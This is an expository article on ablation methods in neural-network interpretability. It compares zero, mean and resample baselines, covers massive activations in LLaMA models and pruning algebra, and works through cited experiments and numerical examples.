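# How to switch off a neural-network feature that is always active

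## What ablation is, and which units are always active

In neural-network research, ablation means overwriting part of a network's internal computation while the network runs and measuring how the output changes. Researchers use it to find out which parts of a network matter for a given task. Engineers then prune the parts that matter least according to these measurements, and automated searches use the measurements to find circuits, the small sets of parts that together produce a behaviour. Ablation resembles a lesion study in neuroscience, except that the researcher has to choose a replacement value, because the rest of the calculation still needs a number there. Zero is one possible replacement value.

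Suppose a unit's activation stays between 9 and 11 on every input tested. A researcher sets it to 0, and the network's output becomes nonsense. The later layers may have needed the information carried by the variation between 9 and 11. Or training may have adjusted those layers to values near 10, so that a 0 pushes them into a range where training didn't constrain what they compute. The result is consistent with both explanations.

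Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the input, from spoofing, the harm that the replacement value itself does. The replacement value can make later layers compute as if the input were different, or it can clash with the remaining activations, giving a combination that no training input produced. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, made nearly the same distinction and expected the extra damage to grow with the distance between the replacement and the unit's default value. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) had already noted that clamping a unit to a very unlikely value would probably ruin performance.

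How much of the damage comes from the disturbance itself seems to depend on the network. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) replaced the output of whole blocks in image classifiers with the block's average output. As a control, they added the same disturbance at the same place but shuffled its channels, which kept its size and made it unrelated to what the block had computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, the real ablation and the control reduced accuracy by almost the same amount, with a pooled difference between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. In DeiT-Small, another image classifier, the real ablation reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than its control. The MambaVision result is a little less striking because ablating one block of that model lowers accuracy by only about a third of a point, which leaves little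 room for a difference.

### Units and their readers

An activation is the number, or array of numbers, that part of a network produces on a particular input. A unit here means any part whose activation a researcher can overwrite. The simplest unit is a neuron, which computes a single number from its inputs. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, that number multiplies a fixed vector of weights, and the product is the neuron's contribution to the rest of the model. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) treat all their units this way, as a fixed write vector times a coefficient $a(x)$ that changes with the input $x$. Ablation overwrites the coefficient but doesn't change the vector.

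Image networks have convolutional channels. The network slides one small filter across the image and computes a response at every position, and the resulting grid of numbers is a channel. Transformers have attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. Pochinkov and colleagues write a head's output at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j A_{i,j} W_V x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the model's representation of the token at position $j$, $W_V$ is a learned matrix, and the weights $A_{i,j}$ come from a softmax, a function whose outputs are positive and sum to one.

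Heads and neurons in a transformer communicate through the residual stream, which Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe as a shared channel that starts with the representation of the input tokens. Each head and each block of neurons takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so any later component can depend on any earlier one. A direction in the stream is also a unit, since a researcher can measure how far the stream's running total extends along it and overwrite that amount. A later component that takes in a unit's output is a downstream reader of that unit, and ablating the unit does its damage by disrupting its readers.

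### Holding a unit at a chosen value

Li and Janson give the general form. Let $\mathcal{M}(x)$ be the model's output on input $x$, and let $\mathcal{M}_A(x, a)$ be its output on the same input with unit $A$ held at the value $a$. The importance of the unit is the gap in performance between the two, averaged over a set of inputs. Everything then hangs on $a$, the baseline. The main choices are these:

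- Zero ablation sets $a$ to 0.
- Mean ablation sets $a$ to the unit's average over a stated set of inputs.
- Resample ablation uses the value the unit took on another input.
- Distribution-matched replacement draws $a$ to fit the unit's normal values in the same context, for instance at the same token position.
- Optimal ablation uses the one constant that harms the model's performance least.

Li and Janson call an ablation total when $a$ is statistically independent of the input $x$, as in zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation. Adding random noise to the unit's own value is only a partial ablation, because some information about $x$ survives.

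Holding a neuron at a constant is equivalent to removing it and adjusting the biases of the next layer, as *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) points out. A bias is the fixed number a neuron adds to its weighted inputs. If neuron $k$ in the next layer computes $\sum_j w_{kj} z_j + b_k$ and neuron $i$ is held at $a$, the bias becomes $b_k + w_{ki}a$ when neuron $i$ is removed. Suppose neuron $i$'s activation always lies between 9 and 11, and $w_{ki}$ is 0.5. It then contributes between 4.5 and 5.5 to neuron $k$'s total, and $b_k$ was learned with that contribution present. Holding neuron $i$ at 10 changes the total by at most 0.5, while holding it at 0 lowers the total by about 5 on every input.

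### Standing level and variation

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits an activation into two parts:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the standing level, which is the unit's average over a stated set of inputs, and $\delta(x)$ is the variation, which is how far the unit departs from that average on input $x$. In the example, $\mu$ is 10 and $\delta$ runs from −1 to +1. Mean ablation removes the variation and keeps the standing level. Zero ablation removes both. A researcher could also subtract 10 from the unit on every input, which removes the standing level and keeps the variation. This loses no information about the input, so if the output still collapses, lost information cannot be the reason.

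The distinction matters only where the standing level is far from zero, and Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, have figures on this from seven language models. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena they found the 1% of units that responded most to it, ablated them, and measured the loss of accuracy at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In five of the models the losses under zero ablation and under mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 across phenomena. Mean activations in those models were tiny, of the order of 0.0001 or less. In GPT-2 XL, where means often lie well away from zero, the correlation fell to 0.541. (Gemma came out in between, at 0.766.)

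The average loss from ablating the control units, a random 1%, rose from 1.68% with zeros to 5.82% with means, while the loss from ablating the selected units barely changed, from 7.61% to 7.88%. The selected units therefore stand out much less under mean ablation. The appendix doesn't make clear whether each unit was set to its own mean or all of them to one pooled mean. A pooled mean could be an unusual value for many individual units, which would help explain the larger loss from ablating random ones.

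A unit's standing level also depends on the chosen set of inputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete information that varies across those inputs and preserve whatever is constant. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), swapping activations between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden exposes components that handle the difference between them, but not a component that registers "political leader", because both prompts have that in common. For open-ended material, it can be hard to find a suitable set of inputs. Partly for this reason, *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation on mathematics problems, and it treats the resulting damage only as evidence that the model needs the heads in some way.

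### Three kinds of always-active unit

A unit is always active if its activation stays away from zero on nearly all ordinary inputs. Units can be always active for different reasons, and "off" does not mean the same thing for all of them.

Some always-active units are nearly constant, so their variation $\delta$ is tiny compared with their mean $\mu$. The best-known examples are the massive activations of large language models, a few very large values that *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) likens to fixed bias terms. Mean ablation barely changes such a unit, so the unit's measured importance will be near zero even if the model depends heavily on the constant.

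Other units vary around a level that is not zero. Ahmad and colleagues studied language models that judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carry slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They describe such a neuron's values on a true statement and its false counterpart as a shared midpoint, plus or minus half of a contrast. The contrast carries the verdict, and the midpoint reflects what the two statements have in common. The midpoint need not be zero, and when it isn't, setting the neuron to zero removes the midpoint as well as the contrast.

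Other units carry information in how active they are. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?* describes a maze-playing network in which the same channels are active for every target, at a different average level for each. As an invented example, a channel might sit at 4 for target A, 8 for target B and 12 for target C. Its mean over equal numbers of each is 8, so mean ablation would set it to the level for target B instead of switching it off. Setting it to zero may be no better, since zero could act as an absence of any target or as an exaggerated version of A.

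Which of these kinds a unit belongs to depends on the reference set. For example, a unit might stay at one level throughout English prose and at another throughout computer code. It would be nearly constant in a test on prose alone, but over a mixture of the two its level would distinguish prose from code.

### Why zero looked like "off"

For some units, zero is the resting state. Many networks have used ReLU neurons, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and output exactly 0 when the input is negative. In the convolutional image networks of *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablating units to zero did significantly less damage than ablating them to their mean. A plausible reason is that these units are often at zero and rarely at their average.

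Sparse autoencoders strengthened the habit of switching units off by setting them to zero. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of learned features, most of which are at zero at any moment. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues such features, lists one that is active on 0.036% of tokens, or about one in 2,800. It makes the model more likely to output word fragments such as "liness", "slate" and "-cut", which can all follow "clean". Setting this feature to zero changes nothing on most tokens, because it is already at zero.

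Neurons in most current language models have no such floor. They use gated functions, which multiply two numbers computed from the neuron's input, a gate and a second factor, and the product can take either sign (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026, *GLUScope*). For example, one neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B writes along the direction for the word "again". On 67.7% of tokens its gate is positive and its other factor is negative, so it pushes against "again". It pushes towards the word in contexts such as "once again", mainly when both factors are negative, which happens on 17.34% of tokens. For this neuron, as for any channel with signed values, zero is a point between two opposite effects.

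An attention head's weights sum to one, so the head always averages over something, and its output is near zero only if the values it averages are small or cancel out. Pochinkov and colleagues plotted the individual activations inside the heads of the language model RoBERTa. Most were distributed symmetrically around zero, which explains why zero and mean ablation both work tolerably well on them, but a minority were not, and one had two peaks, neither at zero. Training also affects whether zero is a normal value. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) says zero is typically out of distribution for networks trained without layer dropout or stochastic depth, which randomly skip parts of the network during training.

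*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) compared pairs of residual-stream activations by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way. If activations were scattered evenly around the origin, their average similarity would be close to zero. In GPT-2 models of four sizes, the average showed a common offset in every layer, while Llama-2 models had a much smaller one. A direction that lines up with the offset has a nonzero baseline. This agrees with what Kryvosheieva and colleagues saw in GPT-2 XL.

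Zero ablation can still be useful. Li and Subramani used it to test whether circuits in language models are specific to their tasks, and they reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation.

### The same question about inputs

Researchers who explain a model's output by scoring its inputs ran into this problem earlier. Integrated gradients, a widely used method, gives input feature $i$ the score

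$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $f$ is the model's output and $x'$ is a baseline input that stands for the absence of information. For images the usual baseline was plain black. But then a black pixel has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and scores nothing, even when it belongs to the black parts of a killer whale that the model has to recognise. Medical data make the difficulty plainer: a blood sugar level of 0 is a fatal reading, not a missing one.

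The proposed substitutes also had problems. Blurring the image barely changes pixels that resemble their neighbours, so smooth regions score low. An image that sets each pixel as far as possible from its original value still contains a lot of information about the original. Random noise can by chance fall close to the true value of some pixels and hide them. Averaging the scores over many baselines drawn from the training images avoids relying on any single one, but a researcher must then justify the choice of a distribution instead of a single value.

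## Setting a unit to zero and setting it to its mean

For the simplest kind of downstream reader, zero ablation and mean ablation differ by a single term. Suppose the reader multiplies the unit's activation $a$ by a fixed weight $w$ and adds the product to everything else it receives. If a researcher holds the unit at a constant $c$, the reader's total is off by $w(a-c)$ on each input. Squaring this error and averaging over inputs gives

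$$\mathbb{E}\left[w^2(a-c)^2\right] = w^2\left[\sigma^2 + (\mu-c)^2\right]$$

where $\mu$ is the unit's standing level and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, the typical size of its variation. Zero ablation puts $c = 0$ and costs $w^2(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$. Mean ablation puts $c = \mu$ and costs $w^2\sigma^2$. No other constant does better than the mean here, because any other value of $c$ adds a positive $(\mu-c)^2$.

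Now take two units that feed the same reader with weight $w = 1$:

| Unit | Standing level $\mu$ | Standard deviation $\sigma$ | Cost of zero ablation | Cost of mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 101 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

Unit A looks about eleven times as important as unit B under zero ablation, but B looks nine times as important as A under mean ablation. Both results are correct. A supplies downstream computation with a large constant and a little information about the input, while B supplies more information and no constant. The constant accounts for 100 of A's 101 points under zero ablation.

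Research on pruning uses the same algebra. *STADE* (Coello de Portugal Mecke, Alyoussef and colleagues, 2025) derives the mean squared error from removing a single weight. It is $(\sigma^2+\mu^2)w^2$ if the reader's bias stays fixed, and $\sigma^2w^2$ if the bias can be adjusted to make up for the lost average. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) gives the version for a unit with many linear readers, where the sum of the squared outgoing weights replaces $w^2$.

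*Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) describes a method that removes the neurons with the lowest variance and shifts their means into the next layer's bias. But the ranking should also include the weight, because variance alone depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If unit A's activation is multiplied by 4 and its outgoing weight is divided by 4, the reader receives exactly what it did before. A's variance is now 16, above B's 9, while $w^2\sigma^2$ is still 1. Asiaee rescaled the neurons of ReLU networks this way, by factors between 0.01 and 100. Although the rescaled networks computed identical functions, the sets of neurons kept by variance ranking overlapped about as much as random sets would. Ranking by variance times squared weight gave the same set every time.

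The formula also treats each unit separately, so it doesn't account for standing levels that cancel. Suppose a unit C has a standing level of −10 and feeds the same reader as A. Zeroing either unit alone shifts the reader's total by 10, in opposite directions, but zeroing both produces no average shift. So two units that each seem indispensable when tested alone may be harmless to remove together.

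Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues pruned one type of layer at a time in Llama-7B, comparing two rules for choosing which weights to remove. Wanda ranks weights by the damage from setting them to zero. The other rule ranks them by the standard deviation of their input and adds a bias to preserve the average output. The unpruned model had a perplexity of 5.68. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. In the layer that combines the outputs of the feed-forward neurons, where inputs often have nonzero averages, the standard-deviation rule gave lower perplexity than Wanda, as the formula predicts. The scores were 5.97 against 5.99 at 50% pruning, and 37.10 against 44.37 at 90%.

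In a different layer, the one that computes attention values, pruning 80% of weights gave a perplexity of 8.40 under Wanda and 689.74 under the standard-deviation rule. The theory predicted no difference, because it assumed that this layer's inputs, which come from a normalisation step, average zero, and in that case the two rules are identical. Some of the inputs must therefore have had nonzero averages, and the rule that keeps those averages did far worse. A small squared error at one layer evidently doesn't guarantee a small effect on the model's predictions.

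### A reader that zeroing switches on

Most readers in a network are not linear over their whole range. Consider a ReLU neuron that computes

$$r(a) = \max(0,\ 12 - a)$$

When $a$ lies between 9 and 11, the neuron's output lies between 1 and 3. Setting $a$ to zero raises the output to 12 on every input, four times its normal maximum, so an experiment meant to remove a signal adds a strong one. If the neuron detects unusually low values of $a$, the rest of the network now computes as though $a$ were unusually low on every input. Holding $a$ at 10 gives an output of 2, in the middle of the normal range.

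A neuron that computes $\max(0, a-8)$ also outputs between 1 and 3 on ordinary inputs, but zeroing the unit makes the neuron output 0. Zero ablation therefore has opposite effects on the two neurons. A drop in accuracy alone doesn't show which effect occurred, but a researcher can find out by recording the neurons' activations during the ablated run and comparing them with their usual range.

Mean ablation can distort a nonlinear reader too. Suppose $a$ is spread evenly between 9 and 11, and the reader computes $\max(0, a-10)$. Its output is zero on half of the inputs and rises to 1 on the others, with an average of 0.25. Setting $a$ to its mean of 10 always gives an output of zero, which is below that average. Holding $a$ at 10.25 would preserve the reader's average output. Asiaee's general formula for the best constant accounts for this by giving more weight to inputs on which the network's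 output is more sensitive to the unit. The formula reduces to the mean only under special conditions, such as a linear reader with squared error.

### Four numbers in LLaMA2-7B

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* provides the clearest experimental contrast between the two baselines. It loosely defines a massive activation as one larger than 100 and about 1,000 times the median size of the activations around it. When the researchers ran a short sentence through LLaMA2-7B, an open language model from Meta, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in the residual stream met this definition. These values were always in the same two channels, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

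Across 100 sequences, the largest of these values averaged 2556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, and the second largest averaged −1507.0 with a standard deviation of 83.0. A value of median size averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. For a linear reader, zeroing the largest activation would therefore cause about 330 times as much mean squared error as setting it to its mean, compared with about 1.4 times for the median value.

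The researchers then overwrote the massive activations at layer 2, where they first appear, and let the rest of the computation run normally. They took the means from one collection of text and tested the model on others.

| LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive activations set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% |

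LLaMA2-13B behaved the same way. Its perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729 when the activations were set to zero, and stayed at 4.88 when they were set to their means. In a control test, zeroing the same number of activations of about median size didn't reduce performance.

The control rules out the idea that editing any four values breaks the model, but it makes a much smaller change than zeroing the massive activations does. Zeroing a median value of 0.2 moves it by 0.2, while zeroing the largest massive activation moves it by more than 2,500. Setting the massive activations to their means is better evidence on whether a large change is enough to break the model. On a typical input, this moves the largest value by something like 141, about 700 times as far as the control moves a median value, and the model's predictions hardly change.

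That is also surprising, because the linear formula predicts a large cost from a standard deviation of 141. The explanation probably lies in the normalisation step between the residual stream and its readers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write this step for Llama models as

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $h$ is the list of $d$ activations at one token and $\lVert h \rVert$ is its length. At a token with massive activations, those few values make up nearly all of the length. If they all grow by 5%, so does the length, and the normalised values stay about the same. Sun and colleagues found that the affected channels do move together, in nearly fixed ratios. The figures for LLaMA2-7B fit this, since both standard deviations are 5.5% of their means. Most of the variation in the massive activations disappears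 before any reader receives it.

Zeroing has a very different effect on the same formula. With massive values of 2,557 and −1,507 in place, the normalisation reduces an ordinary activation of 0.2 to about 0.004. Zeroing the massive values makes the vector much shorter, so the ordinary activations at that token are far larger after normalisation than before. As with the reader $\max(0, 12-a)$, zeroing amplifies signals that the network normally suppresses.

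### What the constant does

The normalised vector at a token with massive activations is almost the same whatever the text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* reports that, once these activations appear, attention heads direct most of their attention to the few tokens that carry them. Those tokens therefore add a nearly constant vector to each head's output, across positions and texts, which is why the paper likens massive activations to bias terms.

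*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) tested the link by deleting the feed-forward block's contribution to the first token at the layers where massive activations arise. This removed the attention sink, the concentration of attention on that token. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, clamped the three massive channels of Llama-3-8B throughout the network. The first token's share of attention fell from 0.675 to 0.049, and the freed attention spread over the other tokens. Because a head's attention weights must sum to one, a head that loses its sink must draw on other tokens, so heads that had mostly been adding a constant begin to mix in information from all over the text.

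Not all language models need massive activations. The researchers who first described them also trained a small GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in each attention head, to supply the bias directly. It performed as well as the standard version and had no massive activations. Sun and colleagues also found that changes to a model's design can suppress massive activations or attention sinks without making language modelling worse. Zeroing the values in LLaMA2-7B shows how much that trained model depends on them, but does not show whether another model could learn to do without them.

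### Models that survived zeroing

The original intervention covered two language models from one family. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated it on 18 models. With the usual beginning-of-sequence marker included, 17 of them had massive activations. Replacing these with their means left perplexity on WikiText almost unchanged in all 17, but the effect of zeros varied enormously:

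| Model | Perplexity on WikiText, unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26.2 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172.25 | 6.90 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
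| Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 | 64.40 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B don't fit the original pattern, and Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B barely do. Falcon-2-11B, Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-2-9B got somewhat worse without collapsing. So a model does not necessarily depend on a very large, nearly constant activation. Setting massive activations to their means was not always harmless either. Without the beginning-of-sequence marker, it raised the perplexity of Gemma-3-4B from 8.47 to 9.00.

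Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would break. They noticed a weak tendency for the damage to be worst in models whose values rise sharply within the first few layers, stay flat through the middle of the network and drop sharply at the end. However, Gemma-7B collapsed without this pattern.

One possible explanation is that the intervention happens at a single layer. Sun and colleagues describe how one early feed-forward block in LLaMA2-7B adds the massive values, the residual stream carries them forward, and a block near the end cancels them by adding nearly the opposite amounts. If only one early block supplies the values, zeroing them there removes them permanently. But Phi-2 and OPT build theirs up gradually over many layers, and Falcon-2-11B adds them in several steps. In such models, later layers may restore much of what a researcher has zeroed, in which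 case the test would underestimate how much the model depends on the values.

Li's experiment is relevant here because it clamped the channels at every layer. The clamp also raised loss (the logarithm of perplexity) from 3.8 to 8.3 in GPT-2 and from 3.4 to 9.2 in Pythia-410m, while clamping three random channels raised it by at most 0.18. Both models kept their attention sinks, so the clamp must have harmed them in a different way than it harmed Llama-3-8B.

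Li's clamp also erased whatever those channels carry at ordinary tokens, and the sample was eight sequences, so the result doesn't prove that GPT-2 needs its massive activations. A cleaner test would zero only the massive values, at the tokens where they occur, in every layer.

### The case for each baseline

Zero ablation tests whether the trained model can do without everything the unit supplies, including its average contribution. This is the relevant test for an engineer who plans to delete the unit without replacing it. Llama's linear layers, for instance, have no biases to absorb that average, and Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues point out that adding a bias requires an extra parameter. Zero ablation also needs no reference set, so two laboratories that zero the same unit make the same change.

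*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) gives a more practical argument for zero. The researchers wanted to find neurons specific to helpfulness or harmlessness in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Mean ablation gave more variable results across their reward models than zero ablation did, so they used zeros to try to avoid unintended changes to the distribution of activations. But stable results aren't evidence that zero is closer to normal activity, because a baseline can push every model off-distribution in the same way.

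Mean ablation tests whether the unit's variation carries information that the model uses, which is usually what researchers want to know when they look for the circuit behind a particular behaviour. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains why zero ablation is considered more aggressive. All components of a transformer write to one residual stream, so zeroing a component that is irrelevant to the task can still push a relevant one off-distribution. When the researchers tried both methods, they had to keep more components in the circuit to maintain good performance with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

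Some of those extra components might be units like A in the two-unit example. A search with zeros has to keep A because the components that read it depend on its constant 10, while a search with means can discard A because the researcher still supplies the 10. The smaller circuit therefore works only with the stored averages of everything outside it.

When a unit's mean activation $\mu$ is close to zero, setting it to zero and setting it to its mean have similar effects, because the average squared changes they cause in the output differ by only $w^2\mu^2$. This explains why Kryvosheieva and colleagues, in their work on grammar, found that the two ablations agreed almost perfectly in the models with near-zero means and much less well in GPT-2 XL. Checking a model's average activations before running an ablation can show whether the choice is likely to matter.

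When a unit's activation is far from zero, the main fault of mean ablation is that it doesn't measure how much the model depends on the unit's constant value. Anyone who pruned the four massive activations from LLaMA2-7B because mean ablation had little effect, without putting their means back, would destroy the model.

Running both ablations takes little compute and gives more information than running either one alone. If the loss is large when the unit is set to zero but almost none when it is set to its mean, this indicates that the unit's constant level matters, or at least that removing it does harm. For a linear reader, the gap between the two losses is exactly $w^2\mu^2$. For other readers, the gap may also include the effect of signals that zeroing has switched on, so a wide gap is a reason to inspect the readers before calling the constant level useful.

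### A mean over what?

Zero is the same number for everyone, but a unit has as many means as there are sets of inputs to average over. Suppose a unit has a level of 4 in English prose and 12 in computer code, with a standard deviation of 1 within each. A researcher ablates it while testing the model on prose, with a linear reader of weight 1:

| Replacement value | Cost on prose |
|---|---|
| Mean over prose (4) | 1 |
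| Mean over equal amounts of prose and code (8) | 17 |
| Mean over code (12) | 65 |
| Zero | 17 |

Setting the unit to its mean over mixed text is no better than setting it to zero here, and setting it to its mean over code is much worse. The mean's advantage in the formula at the start of this section depends on averaging over the same kind of input used in the test.

The mean over a very narrow reference set keeps whatever all the prompts share, such as a repeated name. To avoid this, researchers sometimes average over altered prompts, which Li and Janson call counterfactual mean ablation. If the alteration removes the repeated names, the average no longer carries that signal, although it may carry a new one that the alteration introduced. Li and Subramani averaged over altered versions of the task's prompts when they checked their zero-ablation results.

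Token position can matter even more than the choice of text. If a channel holds 2,557 at the first token of every 4,096-token passage and zero everywhere else, its mean is 2,557 over first tokens but about 0.6 over all tokens. Setting the channel to 0.6 at the first token is practically zero ablation. Owen and colleagues avoided this by computing separate means for massive activations at the first token and at later tokens. Li's clamp used either zero or the median of each channel in each layer. A median over all tokens would also be small, which may be why Li could report the two versions together.

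Li and Janson computed a separate mean for every token position, each from 20,000 samples. In their experiments, the activation at the first position was the same for every input and so carried no information about the input. They left it at its normal value even under zero ablation. In a model such as GPT-2, where the massive activations are at the first token, this would keep them from being zeroed. Another laboratory could zero the first token as well, also call the procedure "zero ablation", and measure something different on the same component.

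Kryvosheieva and colleagues averaged over only the last tokens of grammatical sentences, and they may have pooled all units into one average. If they did, replacing a unit whose mean is $\mu_i$ with the shared average $m$ causes a mean squared change in output of $w^2[\sigma_i^2 + (\mu_i-m)^2]$. This is larger than the change from zero ablation when $m$ is further from $\mu_i$ than zero is.

The same ambiguity arises when researchers overwrite weights instead of activations. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compared replacing parts of a model's weight matrices with zeros and with three kinds of mean, measuring how far each replacement shifted the model's predictions. The mean of the whole matrix was tiny compared with the weights it replaced, so it shifted predictions by nearly the same amount as zero, with a median gap of 0.008 on a logarithmic scale. The gap was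 0.070 for row means and 0.190 for column means.

### When the mean is a value the unit never takes

Even a well-chosen reference set doesn't guarantee a normal value. Suppose unit A is at 9 on half of its inputs and at 11 on the other half. Its mean is 10 and its standard deviation is 1, exactly as in the first example, but the unit is never at 10. A linear reader receives a harmless compromise. A nonlinear reader may not, and three ReLU terms are enough to build one that responds only to values in between:

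$$r(a) = \max(0, a-9) - 2\max(0, a-10) + \max(0, a-11)$$

This reader outputs 0 when $a$ is 9 or 11 and 1 when $a$ is 10. It always outputs 0 on ordinary inputs, but mean ablation makes it output 1 every time. Zero ablation happens to leave its output at 0.

Pochinkov and colleagues observed that a neuron's activations often have one prominent peak, and proposed replacing each activation with the neuron's most common value, which they call naive peak ablation. This helps when a unit has one tall peak and a long tail on one side, because the tail pulls the mean away from normal activity. If a unit has two equal peaks, the researcher has to pick one. Holding unit A at 9 never produces an unfamiliar value of A, but it gives a linear reader an error of 2 instead of 1, and the network receives the signal for 9 on every input, even when A would have been 11. Replacing A's value with its value on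 another input would vary the signal while still using only values that A actually takes.

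## Replacing with values from other inputs

To resample a unit on an input $x$, a researcher draws a second input $x'$, called the donor, at random from a reference set, runs the network on it and records the unit's activation. The researcher then runs the network on $x$ with the recorded activation in place of the unit's own, and measures how much worse the output gets. The result of a single draw depends too much on chance, so the researcher averages this measurement over many pairs of inputs.

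For a linear reader with weight $w$, the cost is easy to work out. Let $a$ be the unit's own activation and $a'$ the donor's. Both have the same mean, and they vary independently, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[w^2(a-a')^2\right] = w^2(\sigma^2+\sigma^2) = 2w^2\sigma^2$$

This is exactly twice the damage done by mean ablation. Half comes from losing the unit's own variation, and half from adding the donor's variation, which reaches the reader as if it were information about $x$. In the earlier example, the damage is now 2 for unit A (mean 10, standard deviation 1) and 18 for unit B (mean 0, standard deviation 3). The ranking is the same as under mean ablation, but resampling B does twice as much damage as setting it to zero, which did 9. For a linear reader, resampling does less damage than zeroing only if the unit's mean is more than one standard deviation from zero.

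Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the same factor of two for linear regression when you shuffle one column of the data and leave the others in place. A similar factor appears in GPT-2. Li and Janson compared several baselines with the least harmful constant on a task of working out who receives an object. For the median component, that constant did 33.0% as much damage as the mean and 17.7% as much as resampling. These are separate medians, so dividing them doesn't give an exact ratio, but they suggest that resampling did a little under twice as much damage as the mean.

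The error doubles only if the researcher scores each draw separately. Averaging the reader's output over $K$ donors before computing the error reduces it to $w^2\sigma^2(1+1/K)$, which approaches the error from mean ablation as $K$ grows. For a nonlinear reader, averaging the outputs is different from inserting the average activation. For the unit that is always at 9 or 11, inserting the mean of 10 activates a reader that responds only to values in between, but inserting a donor's value of 9 or 11 does not.

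*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for resampling based on what researchers usually mean when they call a component unimportant. They mean that the network doesn't depend on which of the component's values goes with which input, though it may still need the values to have their usual spread. They seldom mean that the network would work with any value there, since a huge number would break almost any model. Resampling preserves the spread and removes the link to the input.

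Replacing a feature's value with one from another input also preserves its usual level, so, like mean ablation, it can't reveal whether the model depends on that constant level. For example, if the replacement values for LLaMA2-7B's largest massive activation come from the same token in other inputs, most will be within a few hundred of 2,557.

The choice of donors determines the size of the disturbance. Ahmad and colleagues, who studied neurons that carry a true-or-false verdict, express any replacement value $v$ as a dose:

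$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between the neuron's values on a true statement and its false counterpart, and $\Delta$ is the difference between those values. Suppose the midpoint is 5 and a donor supplies 8. If the two values differ by 2, the dose is −3. If they differ by only 0.5, the same donor gives a dose of −12. The experimenter chose neither number. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this undermines research on self-repair, in which later components seem to compensate for an ablated one, because the measured compensation grows with a dose that varies between studies and between random draws.

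### Normal values in abnormal combinations

Resampling always inserts a value that is normal for the unit on its own, but that value may not fit the activations around it. Suppose units $u$ and $v$ are always equal and range from 9 to 11. A later neuron that computes $\max(0, u-v)$ outputs 0 on every ordinary input. If a researcher resamples $u$ alone, it might become 10.8 while $v$ stays at 9.3, and the neuron would output 1.5. Li and Janson describe this kind of spoofing as conflicting information.

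Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that combinations a network never produces by itself are almost unavoidable. In their simplest case, the pairs of values the network produces fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its top point gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, about 41% further out than the edge. Enough swaps will also give a point outside any other shape, unless the shape is a box whose sides line up with the coordinates, so that each unit's range doesn't depend on the other units' values.

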